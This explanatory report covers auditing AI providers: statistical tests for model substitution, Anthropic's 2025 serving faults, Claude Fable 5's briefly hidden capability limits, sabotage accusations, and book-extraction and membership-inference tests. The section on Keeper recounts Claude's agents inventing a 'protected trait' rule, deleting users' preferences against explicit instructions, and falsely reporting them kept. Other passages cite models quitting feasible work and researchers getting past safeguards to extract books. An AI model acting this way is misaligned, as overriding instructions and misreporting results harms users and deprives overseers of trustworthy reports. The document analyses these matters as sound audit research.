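Gao and colleagues' test repeats each prompt about ten times, and a provider could learn to spot that. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition by taking prompts from real conversations and sending each to the API once. The tester generates 100 answers to the same prompt with the published model, ranks all 101 by how predictable their words are to that model, and notes where the API's answer falls. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to land at any rank, so ranks that bunch up over many prompts mean the models differ.

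Zhu and colleagues averaged each test's power over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. Against a 4-bit version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the rank test averaged 0.39 and the equality test 0.21. Neither test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral.

In trials on live services, the rank test found significant differences in Llama-3.2-3B at two providers, Nebius and Novita. The equality test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, while the rank test rarely did. The equality test had correctly detected a difference, but one that no customer would care about. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the equality test rarely flagged the model either.

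Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *API-TAIL* that the problem extends beyond a missing space. Honest providers choose their own sampling settings, repetition penalties and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. A fair test has to accept all of these choices and still detect a substituted model. When Mei and colleagues adapted the two older tests to accept them, neither had any power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.

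One way to detect partial substitution relies on the fact that a change of settings affects all the answers, while substituting another model for some requests affects only those answers. The tester runs the claimed model locally and measures how likely it was to produce each answer from the API. The tester then adjusts the model's temperature, which controls randomness, until the answers as a whole are about as likely as expected. Answers that remain very unlikely probably came from another model. If there are more of them than a change of settings alone would produce, the tester flags the endpoint.

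Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints they classed as honest, and the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the test caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and testing conditions. When answers were long, it almost never caught one close substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model served from the developer's own platform. When answers were short, it also failed to flag endpoints with 4-bit weights. The team works for the company TokenRhythm and adapted the rival tests itself, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

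Better prompts can also reduce the number of queries needed. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for random digits or strings, because each model departs from true randomness in its own way. Suppose that the substitute returns a certain string half the time and the true model never does. If the provider substitutes every answer, three queries give a better than 80% chance of seeing the string. If it substitutes a tenth of the answers, passing 80% takes 32 queries, which is roughly ten times as many rather than a hundred times.

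For commercial models, the researchers simulated a provider that replaced 30% of its answers with another model's. With 80 queries, their test detected the substitution 85% of the time on average and estimated the replaced share to within about four percentage points. These results cover 218 of 272 pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 as too hard, often because the two models were closely related. A provider looking for a cheap substitute might well choose a closely related model.

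The same team compared a single open-weight model across providers and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. If nearly every provider differs from every other, even honest providers would violate a law that required answers identical to a reference, so the law would have to state which differences are acceptable.

### Closed models: change without a cause

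Outsiders cannot run a closed model, but they can compare a reseller's answers with those of a provider they trust. *KBF* (2026) did this for 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. For each model, the researchers recorded reference answers through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, after fixing the provider and switching off automatic rerouting. If the trusted provider had altered the model, the test would treat the altered version as genuine.

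This check isn't possible when a developer serves its own closed model, because only the developer can supply a reference. Outsiders can still use the same equality test to compare answers saved today with answers from next month. The test can show that something changed, but it can't identify the cause, which could be a new version, quantization, a different system prompt or a software fault. It also can't detect a change made before the first sample.

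In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving money. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, blames three software faults:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
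- From 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- A code change deployed at about the same time exposed a compiler fault that could make the most probable next token disappear from consideration.

During the first fault, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got several bad answers in a row while others saw nothing wrong.

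An outsider could hardly have measured the first fault when it began. Suppose it changed answers as much as the substitute in the earlier example did, from 60% "A" to 50%. When the fault affected 0.8% of requests, the overall share of "A" answers would have fallen by 0.08 percentage points, and a tester would have needed about 5.9 million answers from before and after to detect the change. At 16% of requests, about 15,000 would have been enough, but the tester would have had to collect the later ones within the worst hour. Anyone who saw the Thai characters could tell without statistics that something was wrong, but couldn't tell from them what it was.

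Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, even though it had the servers, the code and the logs. Its regular evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The company also states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders cannot verify that claim by querying Claude, although the company's account is more believable because it is detailed and partly embarrassing.

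### Labels, notices and attestation

A provider could label every answer with the exact model version and the precision of its weights. This would show customers when an honest provider switches models, as when Claude Fable 5 falls back to another model. A dishonest provider could attach a false label, and customers could check it only with an equality test, which has its own error rates. Even a truthful label would not have exposed the August 2025 routing fault unless it also named the serving configuration, because the misrouted requests still went to Sonnet 4.

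Change notices would give the date and nature of every change. Outsiders can check them only in part, because a tester with dated samples can catch a large unannounced change but will miss small or partial ones. A company also cannot give notice of a fault it has not found. Anthropic's notice of 9 September, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, came five weeks after the first fault began. It described the affected Sonnet 4 requests as "a small percentage" and the incident as resolved. The later account gives the 16% peak and shows that the fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its running log of the incident, added on 12 September that one of the faults had also affected another model, Opus 3.

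Notices of deliberate changes might have helped more. Anthropic admits that its staff did not immediately connect a sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. If the company had published a log of such changes, outsiders could have looked for the connection too.

Of these remedies, only hardware attestation gives the customer something to check directly. The provider runs the model in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware computes a hash, a short code derived from the software and weights loaded there, and signs it with a key that the provider cannot copy. The customer compares the signed hash with the published hash of the claimed model. The hashes do not match if even one weight differs, so the comparison would detect quantization, which most tests of output text miss.

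The slowdown from this protection appears modest. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected system produced 943 tokens per second and the unprotected one 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. They did not test a model large enough to need many chips, so the slowdown for the largest models could be different.

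Attestation needs the provider's cooperation, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Cai and colleagues add that the software around the model should be open, since a hash is of little use if nobody knows what the code does. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the manufacturer, but Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

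The developer of a closed model could publish the hash without publishing the weights. Customers could then confirm that they were getting the same model as last month, or the one an auditor had examined, but not that it performed well. Attestation would also not have prevented the faults of 2025, because faulty software also has a valid hash.

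## The unannounced limits in Claude Fable 5

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that it did so even when people asked about something else. Anyone on X could read the replies, but nobody outside xAI could tell what had caused them. New training, a changed system prompt or a fault in the surrounding software could all have produced the same replies.

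According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, Grok's replies included the explanation that its system prompt told it to accept the story as real and to work it into unrelated answers. This was weak evidence because language models often invent explanations, though this one turned out to be roughly right.

xAI confirmed this, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that on 16 May the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, as it had for an incident in February. In its statement, which IT-Online reproduces, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public can comment on each change. Outsiders can now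 compare the prompts with Grok's behaviour, but they have to trust that xAI publishes the prompts it uses. Grok had also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, and xAI did not make clear whether the same change caused this.

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was deliberately weakening some of Claude Fable 5's answers without telling the people who received them. The public learned this before anyone could point to an effect on the answers.

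### What the system card disclosed

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two have the same weights. Fable was for general use and had extra safeguards. Mythos was for a small number of vetted partners, for whom Anthropic had lifted the relevant safeguards.

The safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier LLMs (the most advanced large language models). For all but the last, users could see when Anthropic had intervened. For example, Anthropic sent flagged cybersecurity questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user.

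Anthropic treated the fourth subject differently. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. It covered requests such as how to build pipelines for a model's initial training, how to spread training over many machines and how to design AI chips. Fable would go on answering these requests, but less well, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic gave three examples of how it might do this:

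- **Prompt modification** changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction that the user never sees.
- **Steering vectors** are sets of numbers that the provider adds to the model's activations while it works, to push its answers in a chosen direction.
- **Parameter-efficient fine-tuning** trains a small set of additional weights, which the provider can switch on for some requests and leave off for others.

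Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it worried that Claude might help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards, a statement that Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also quotes. Anthropic admitted it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

Some press accounts did not clearly separate the hidden limits from the visible safeguards. The full headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) refers to requests downgraded "for national security concerns". That description fits the biology and cybersecurity redirects, which users could see from the start, better than it fits the hidden limits. Distillation also had its own visible safeguard, so the hidden limits were not aimed at it.

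The criticism came from people who had read the 319-page card, not from customers who had noticed bad answers. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it began within hours of the release. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limits visible.

Under the new arrangement, when a request on Claude's website or apps is flagged, the user gets an answer from an Opus model and a notice naming that model. A flagged API request gets a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has chosen automatic fallback, in which case the response records the switch.

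Anthropic revised the card on 11 June. In the changelog, it lists the sections that changed and says that an earlier version of the card described "the initial version" of the safeguards, but does not mention that the initial version was hidden. Anyone who wants the original wording of the main passage has to find a copy, such as the one on Willison's blog. Because a developer can rewrite a disclosure like this, it is a poor record unless somebody keeps the old versions.

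### What users could have noticed

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is 3 requests in 10,000. By the rule of three, a tester would need to draw about 10,000 requests at random from all of Fable's traffic to have a 95% chance of including at least one that the limits affected.

But no customer sends a random sample of everybody's requests. Suppose the limits affected exactly 0.1% of organisations, and every organisation sent the same number of requests. About 30% of the requests from affected organisations would get a weakened answer. An affected organisation would have a 95% chance of getting at least one weakened answer in nine requests, while any other organisation could send millions of requests and get none. Large customers send far more requests than small ones, so the real figures would differ, but random sampling was clearly a bad way to look for these limits.

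A user who received a weakened answer would probably not have recognised it. An engineer might ask for code to train a model on thousands of chips and get code that works but leaves the chips idle a fifth of the time. Anthropic may have weakened the answer, or Fable may be unable to do better, and she has no full-strength answer to compare it with. If testers recognise only one weakened answer in a hundred, they need a million random requests instead of 10,000.

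Outsiders could have tested for the limits more effectively once Anthropic had said which subject they covered. A tester could write difficult engineering tasks in two versions, one for a frontier LLM project and one for, say, a weather-forecasting project. If the two versions were equally hard but Fable did markedly worse on the LLM version, a hidden limit would be a good explanation.

Suppose Fable normally completes 70% of such tasks and the limit cuts this to 60%. The sample-size formula for detecting a substituted model gives about 350 answers for each version, or 700 in all. A tester who did not know which subject was limited, and had to try 100, would also need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate among the 100 subjects raises the requirement to about 840 answers per version on each subject, or 168,000 in all, and somebody would have to judge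 the quality of every answer.

Outsiders could therefore have inferred the limits in principle, but hardly anyone would have attempted the test without the paragraph in the card. That paragraph made the test feasible for a small team. Outsiders had about two days to try it before Anthropic withdrew the limits.

### Why Anthropic hid the limits

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained its reasoning. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard can be aimed more narrowly, which let the company release Fable quickly with "very few false positives" (harmless requests caught by mistake).

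Suppose that one rewording in twenty gets a forbidden request past the classifier, the program that flags requests. A user who sees every block can keep rewording until a request gets through, which takes twenty attempts on average, and knows at once which one worked. If the limit is hidden, the user gets twenty plausible answers and has to work out which one is at full strength.

A developer who expects probing must also block reworded requests, and so blocks more harmless ones. Suppose that 300 in every million requests concern frontier development. A narrow classifier might catch 270 of them and wrongly flag about 100 of the other requests, or one in 10,000. A broader one might catch 290 but wrongly flag about 1,000, or one in 1,000, so more than three-quarters of its flags would fall on harmless requests. After the reversal, Anthropic's spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see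 more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

Disclosure can weaken a safeguard, which may harm people who have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason not to attach notices to individual requests, because attackers learn from them, but a much weaker reason not to state publicly that a limit exists. Anthropic published such a statement, along with examples of its methods, and evidently did not think this would defeat the safeguard's purpose.

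Even for individual notices, the argument for secrecy is weaker than it looks, because secrecy would have protected Anthropic least against its targets, the organisations that build frontier models. They have the engineers to recognise poor training code and the machines to test it on, so they could probably find the full-strength answer among the twenty. A graduate student whose harmless request triggered the limit by mistake would be much less likely to notice.

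Mistakes are also harder to correct when nobody can see them. A user who sees a mistaken block can complain, reword the request or switch to another model. When an answer is silently weakened instead, the user does none of these things, so the developer receives no complaints and may underestimate its error rate. Outsiders could not check the claim of "very few false positives".

Anthropic's other safeguards suggest that a visible limit can work, given time. The company reported in the same card that Fable 5's visible cybersecurity safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break, after testing that included outside experts and rewards for people who found weaknesses. By November, if its own figures are right, it had also reduced false positives. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports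 that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. These figures don't cover frontier LLM development, but they indicate that many of the drawbacks of visible limits came from launching before the classifiers were ready.

### Two objections, one of them answered

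Many people objected to the secrecy. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, wrote that losing access to leading models in an underhand way was "appalling", and called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the case of those who see AI safety as a cover for monopoly. Goldman, who collected these reactions, notes that they came from both Anthropic's regular opponents and safety experts who usually side with it.

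Unannounced limits can corrupt research. Suppose a team invents a training method and asks Fable to write code for both it and the standard method. If the classifier flags only the request about the new method, that method gets worse code and may lose the comparison as a result. The team would then publish a false result in good faith, and another team that also used Fable might repeat the error. An open refusal would have delayed the first team without corrupting its result.

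Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead work at Anthropic on an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would hurt people who apply AI to cancer or Alzheimer's disease. His claim was broader than what Anthropic wrote in the card, where it described a narrow target and expected no effect on the vast majority of AI research. But a cancer researcher could not check where the limits began and had to rely on Anthropic's description. Because the limits were secret, everyone working near that boundary had reason to doubt their results, including many people whose answers the limits had never affected.

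Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase its power over them. Willison welcomed the visible limits but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals. Anthropic's reversal addressed the objection to secrecy but not the objection to the restriction. Whether a leading company should withhold help from its rivals is a question about competition and risk, which outsiders can debate once they know about the limits.

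### Claims of sabotage in November 2026

Anthropic took another approach in the next versions, released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026) reports that during training, Anthropic deliberately restrained some research abilities that could directly speed up AI development, keeping them at about the level of another of its models, Claude Opus 5.5.

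Later that month, developers began to post that Claude was sabotaging their machine-learning work. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* reports that Pietro Schirano, a startup founder who had a contract with Anthropic, accused Claude of trying to ruin AI research at every stage. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage to keep his work from reaching Claude.

Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) relays two detailed complaints. The first came from Astropulse, an artist who makes image models for pixel art. He posted pictures from a model that Claude had helped build, which still produced broken figures after 24,000 training steps, while a model built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He also complained that Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it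 had described, although the tests passed.

The pictures show that one project went badly and another went well, but they don't establish why, because the two models may have differed in design, data and luck. To test the accusation, someone would have to give both assistants the same specification many times and have judges score the results without knowing which assistant produced them.

Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the dating service Keeper, made the other complaint. He had asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code, and Neon reported that Claude had. Phrasing the question that way makes a yes more likely. A useful control would be to ask Neon the same question about code from other models and from people, without revealing who wrote it, and count how often it reported sabotage.

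Kozloski then published better evidence: a timeline that his engineer drew from Claude's work logs, internal messages and the history of the code, with Neon writing the summary. As he tells it:

- On 15 October, an engineer told Claude to test every preference about looks that members had listed, including skin tone.
- On 20 October, the head of machine learning said to keep each preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within two hours, helper agents working for Claude had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and shelved both ethnicity and skin tone.
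- On 22 October, Claude told the engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. A review agent recommended leaving the decision to a person, but the agent fixing the code deleted them anyway.
- On 19 November, Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was in.

Keeper calculated that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The rule was also crude, because a member who asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too, and the code discarded preferences about features the model did not track, such as freckles.

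If the timeline is accurate, Claude's agents overrode a clear instruction and gave the staff a false account of the result. This is a serious failure, but not evidence that Anthropic ordered it. The code history lists Opus 5.5 as co-author, and the deletion happened more than two weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so the training limits in Fable 5.2 cannot explain the deletion. Dating preferences also have nothing to do with frontier LLM development.

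### Anthropic's denial

Edwin Arbus, a spokesman for Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage its users. Soha reports that he also denied that Anthropic was weakening answers about AI research when it served them, though he acknowledged that it had done so for the first two days of Fable 5. He suggested that some critics were relying on the outdated description of that model. He said the limits in Fable 5.2 reduced what the model could do and did not make it secretly spoil work.

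Arbus attributed the complaints to excessive caution. During long tasks, Claude sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them too strictly. He said that Anthropic's staff had seen this, and that it also occurred in models without the new training limits, including Opus 5.5. This explanation fits the "protected trait" rule at Keeper well, but it does not explain why Claude told the staff that the preferences were still there.

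Anthropic's tests had already found a related fault. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) gives figures from the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On open-ended research problems, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium- and high-difficulty sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. Changes to the instructions and the software that manages the model's work could reduce early stops.

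These figures give Arbus some support because they show a fault that users could mistake for sabotage. Older models may also be too cautious, but the rate of unfinished work rose between 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic introduced the training limits in 5.2. The limits might have contributed to the rise, or another change in training might have caused it. Arbus's answer leaves this question open, and comparing two versions that differ in many ways cannot settle it.

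Users tried to settle the matter by confronting Claude, and they took its apologies as confessions. Drew Breunig, founder of the company Cmpnd, replied that the apologies prove nothing, because chatbots nearly always apologise, even when their original choice was right. He also thought that Anthropic had lost the trust of people at the forefront of AI, partly because it admitted to limiting Fable 5.2. The June episode had made the accusation believable, because Anthropic had secretly weakened answers before and was now asking users to accept that it had stopped.

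### How to tell a limit from an error

A bad answer about AI research could come from a limit Anthropic applies when serving the answer, a limit it trained into the model, or an ordinary error. Outsiders can rarely tell which from a single answer. They may be able to tell from a large set of answers, though the company's records would be even more useful.

| Explanation | Pattern in the answers | Evidence in the company's records |
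|---|---|---|
| Serving-time limit | Quality falls when the wording touches the restricted subject, and can change overnight | A flag on the request, and a log of what the safeguard altered |
| Training-time limit | Weakness in one kind of work, however the user words the request, in every product with the same weights | Training plans, and results from versions trained without the limit |
| Ordinary error | Failures in many subjects, which come and go when the user repeats the request | No flag and no plan to limit the ability, with similar failures in other models |

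These patterns can appear even when there is no limit. A model may be weak at chip design because its training data contained little about it, and a rise in errors after an update may look like a new limit. The paired tasks described above are the best test for a serving-time limit, provided that the two versions are equally hard. They would be less useful for detecting a training-time limit, because the model would do the restricted kind of work poorly in both versions.

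Outsiders can observe the weakness that a training-time limit causes, but not the intention behind it. Suppose one developer deliberately holds a model's research ability at last year's level, while another tries to improve its model's ability and fails. The two models could give the same answers to every question. The decision to hold back is therefore hidden, and the public knows about the one in Fable 5.2 because Anthropic announced it. An auditor could check such an announcement by testing versions from before and after the limit, or by training the model further to see how quickly the ability returns. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, so giving outside examiners access is practical. However, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 showed more signs of evaluation awareness than other recent Claude models.

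Sabotage is a stronger claim than any of the three explanations in the table. To support it, a user would need evidence that the model could do the work, did it badly anyway and hid this. Repeated success on a disguised version of the task would help show that the model could do the work. Logs of the model's intermediate steps, like those Keeper published, could show whether a bad result was deliberate or a mistake.

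Collections of complaints are much weaker evidence, because even rare errors produce many complaints when a model is widely used. Suppose 100,000 developers each run ten sessions in a week, and 6% of sessions leave work unfinished for innocent reasons. That makes 60,000 unfinished sessions. If the failures are independent, about 1,900 developers will have at least three, and some of them may well conclude that the model is working against them. To find out whether failures cluster around AI research, someone would have to count the successes too, and compare the failure rate for AI research with the rate for other work of similar difficulty.

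Anthropic has the records for such a count. Arbus asked users with unfinished tasks to send their session identifiers, which Claude displays in response to the command "/status", so that staff could trace the causes. Staff could then check whether a safeguard had acted on a particular session, but the user would have to trust their answer. An independent auditor with access to the logs could sample sessions at random instead of relying on those that angry users submit, and could check whether Anthropic had recorded every intervention.

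## Tracing books in a model's training data

A novelist who suspects that an AI company trained a model on her book can query the model like any other customer. The answers may show that the text of her book was in the training data, but not whether the company bought the book, licensed it or took it from a pirate site. How the company obtained books decided the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that information came from the company's own records.

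A model's summary of a book is weak evidence that the model was trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) mentions authors who sued OpenAI and offered ChatGPT's summary of their book as evidence. A model trained on reviews and a Wikipedia page, but not the book, might produce the same summary. A novelist needs the model to produce details that it could have got only from the text.

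### Memorisation and extraction

A model has memorised a passage if training left the passage encoded in its weights. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. Extraction is evidence of memorisation, but a model may have memorised passages that nobody has managed to extract.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

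p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

This product is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the passage only about 0.5% of the time. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. Hardly anyone could predict a novelist's next word that confidently without having seen the sentence before.

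They repeated the calculation every ten characters in each of 200 books, for 14 open-weight models. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used. The table shows results for three models whose training data included Books3. Each figure is the share of a book that lies in passages the model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

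| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 1% or more | The same, 50% or more | *Sandman Slim*, 1% or more | The same, 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly exact copy of the whole 304-page book. It memorised much less of most of the 200 books, such as *Sandman Slim*. On average, the researchers could extract only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages from the model. AI companies cite averages like this when they call memorisation a rare bug, but a low average doesn't help the owners of *1984*, which the same model memorised almost entirely.

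To check for false alarms, the researchers also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models were trained. They extracted nothing except copyright notices and popular quotations. They then tested Phi 4, whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books, on a Books3 title by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It reproduced four short passages, all famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. An author therefore can't rely on passages that other people often quote as evidence that a model was trained on their book.

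### Books from commercial models

Without a closed model's weights or full token probabilities, researchers have to make the model write out the text and then compare it with the book. *Extracting books from production language models* tested four commercial models in this way in August and September 2025. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) counts only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were:

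| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported their best run, so the table isn't a ranking. They had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. Even the 4% from GPT-4.1 amounts to about 3,200 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after all four models' training data ended, and extracted nothing from any of them.

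Long extracted passages are strong evidence that a model was trained on a text, because it is very unlikely to produce them by chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues estimate the false-positive rate, the chance of accusing a developer that never used the text, as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. If each of 50 tokens had two equally plausible options, there would be 2⁵⁰ continuations, about a million billion, and a tester who tried 1,000 prompts would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of a false match. Real continuations are not equally likely, and their number is hard to estimate, but for a passage of several thousand words the chance of a false match is tiny even under a rough estimate.

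### Why a failed extraction proves nothing

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was a plaintiff in a copyright case against Meta. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which included his book, yet Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of the book from Llama. If Kadrey had relied on extraction alone, he might have concluded that Meta had never used it.

The result also depends on the tester's method. The researchers extracted about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

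A commercial model may also fail to reproduce a book because a safeguard blocks the text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* at the end of the first chapter, so the test couldn't show whether it had memorised the second. None of the four models produced *The Duchess War*, a romance novel that is also in Books3. An outsider can't tell whether the developers didn't train on it, the models trained on it without memorising it, or a safeguard blocked it.

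### Looking for fainter traces

Membership inference tries to detect texts that a model was trained on but does not reproduce. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) presented an early version for models that sort records into categories. One of its examples used hospital discharge records, where merely learning that a person's record was in the training data could reveal a hospital stay.

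The tester usually measures the probability that a language model gives to the words of a text. Training on the text should raise that probability. But some texts are predictable anyway, so the tester also needs to know what probability the model would give the text without having been trained on it. In the strongest tests, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the suspect model resembles.

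Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this on an unusually large scale, training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each on a random half of a pool of web texts. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text left out of it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

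The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained only once on each text and on a typical amount of data for their size. It reached 0.797 for a model trained on its data ten times. Larger models were not consistently easier to test than smaller ones.

The researchers also looked at the 1,000 texts that the test had most confidently identified as training data for one model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected from guessing. None of the 713 was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so membership inference can detect training texts that extraction misses.

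The 71% figure depends on half of the pool having been training data. If only a tenth of the candidate texts had been, the same test with the same threshold would have been correct about 22% of the time. An author doesn't know what share of books like hers a company used, so she can't tell from the test result alone whether her claim is more likely true than not, which is generally the standard in a civil court.

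She also could not run this test. Hayes and colleagues knew the training method and chose the data themselves. An author testing a commercial model knows neither the method nor the data, and cannot afford to train even one comparable model. Weaker tests don't need reference models, but in controlled trials they often do little better than guessing.

### The missing comparison

A better test would not solve the problem, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues. To make a convincing accusation, the author has to show that her result would be unlikely if the developer had not trained the model on her book. That requires knowing how the same model would behave if it had been trained without the book. Nobody outside the company can build that model, so outsiders cannot calculate the false-positive rate.

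To test whether a model was trained on a particular book, researchers have compared that book with others published after the model's training ended, which cannot have been in the training data. But newer books mention newer events and may differ in style, so the older book may register as more familiar to the model even if it was trained on neither. Choosing books from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but it only helps authors who published around that date. The developer may also have collected its books years before the official cut-off.

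Another substitute is an unpublished draft. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages, but not on the novels. The model will still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a draft about Leo Osborne, because so many of those pages discuss Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

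Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that the tests also often flag texts that merely resemble something in the training data. They describe a trial in which the accused company discredits an auditor by demonstrating these errors to the court. A company could also hide its use of a book by training on a paraphrase. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers this possibility and concludes that existing tests respond mainly to features such as wording.

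These objections apply to using membership inference as proof. It may still help a researcher choose which books to investigate further, because a false lead wastes only time.

### Completing text that a developer removed

Even extraction can mislead if the passage is short. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could supply from the first. They then deleted those sequences from the data and retrained from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the sequences when they deleted only exact copies. This fell to about 1% when they also deleted every passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence.

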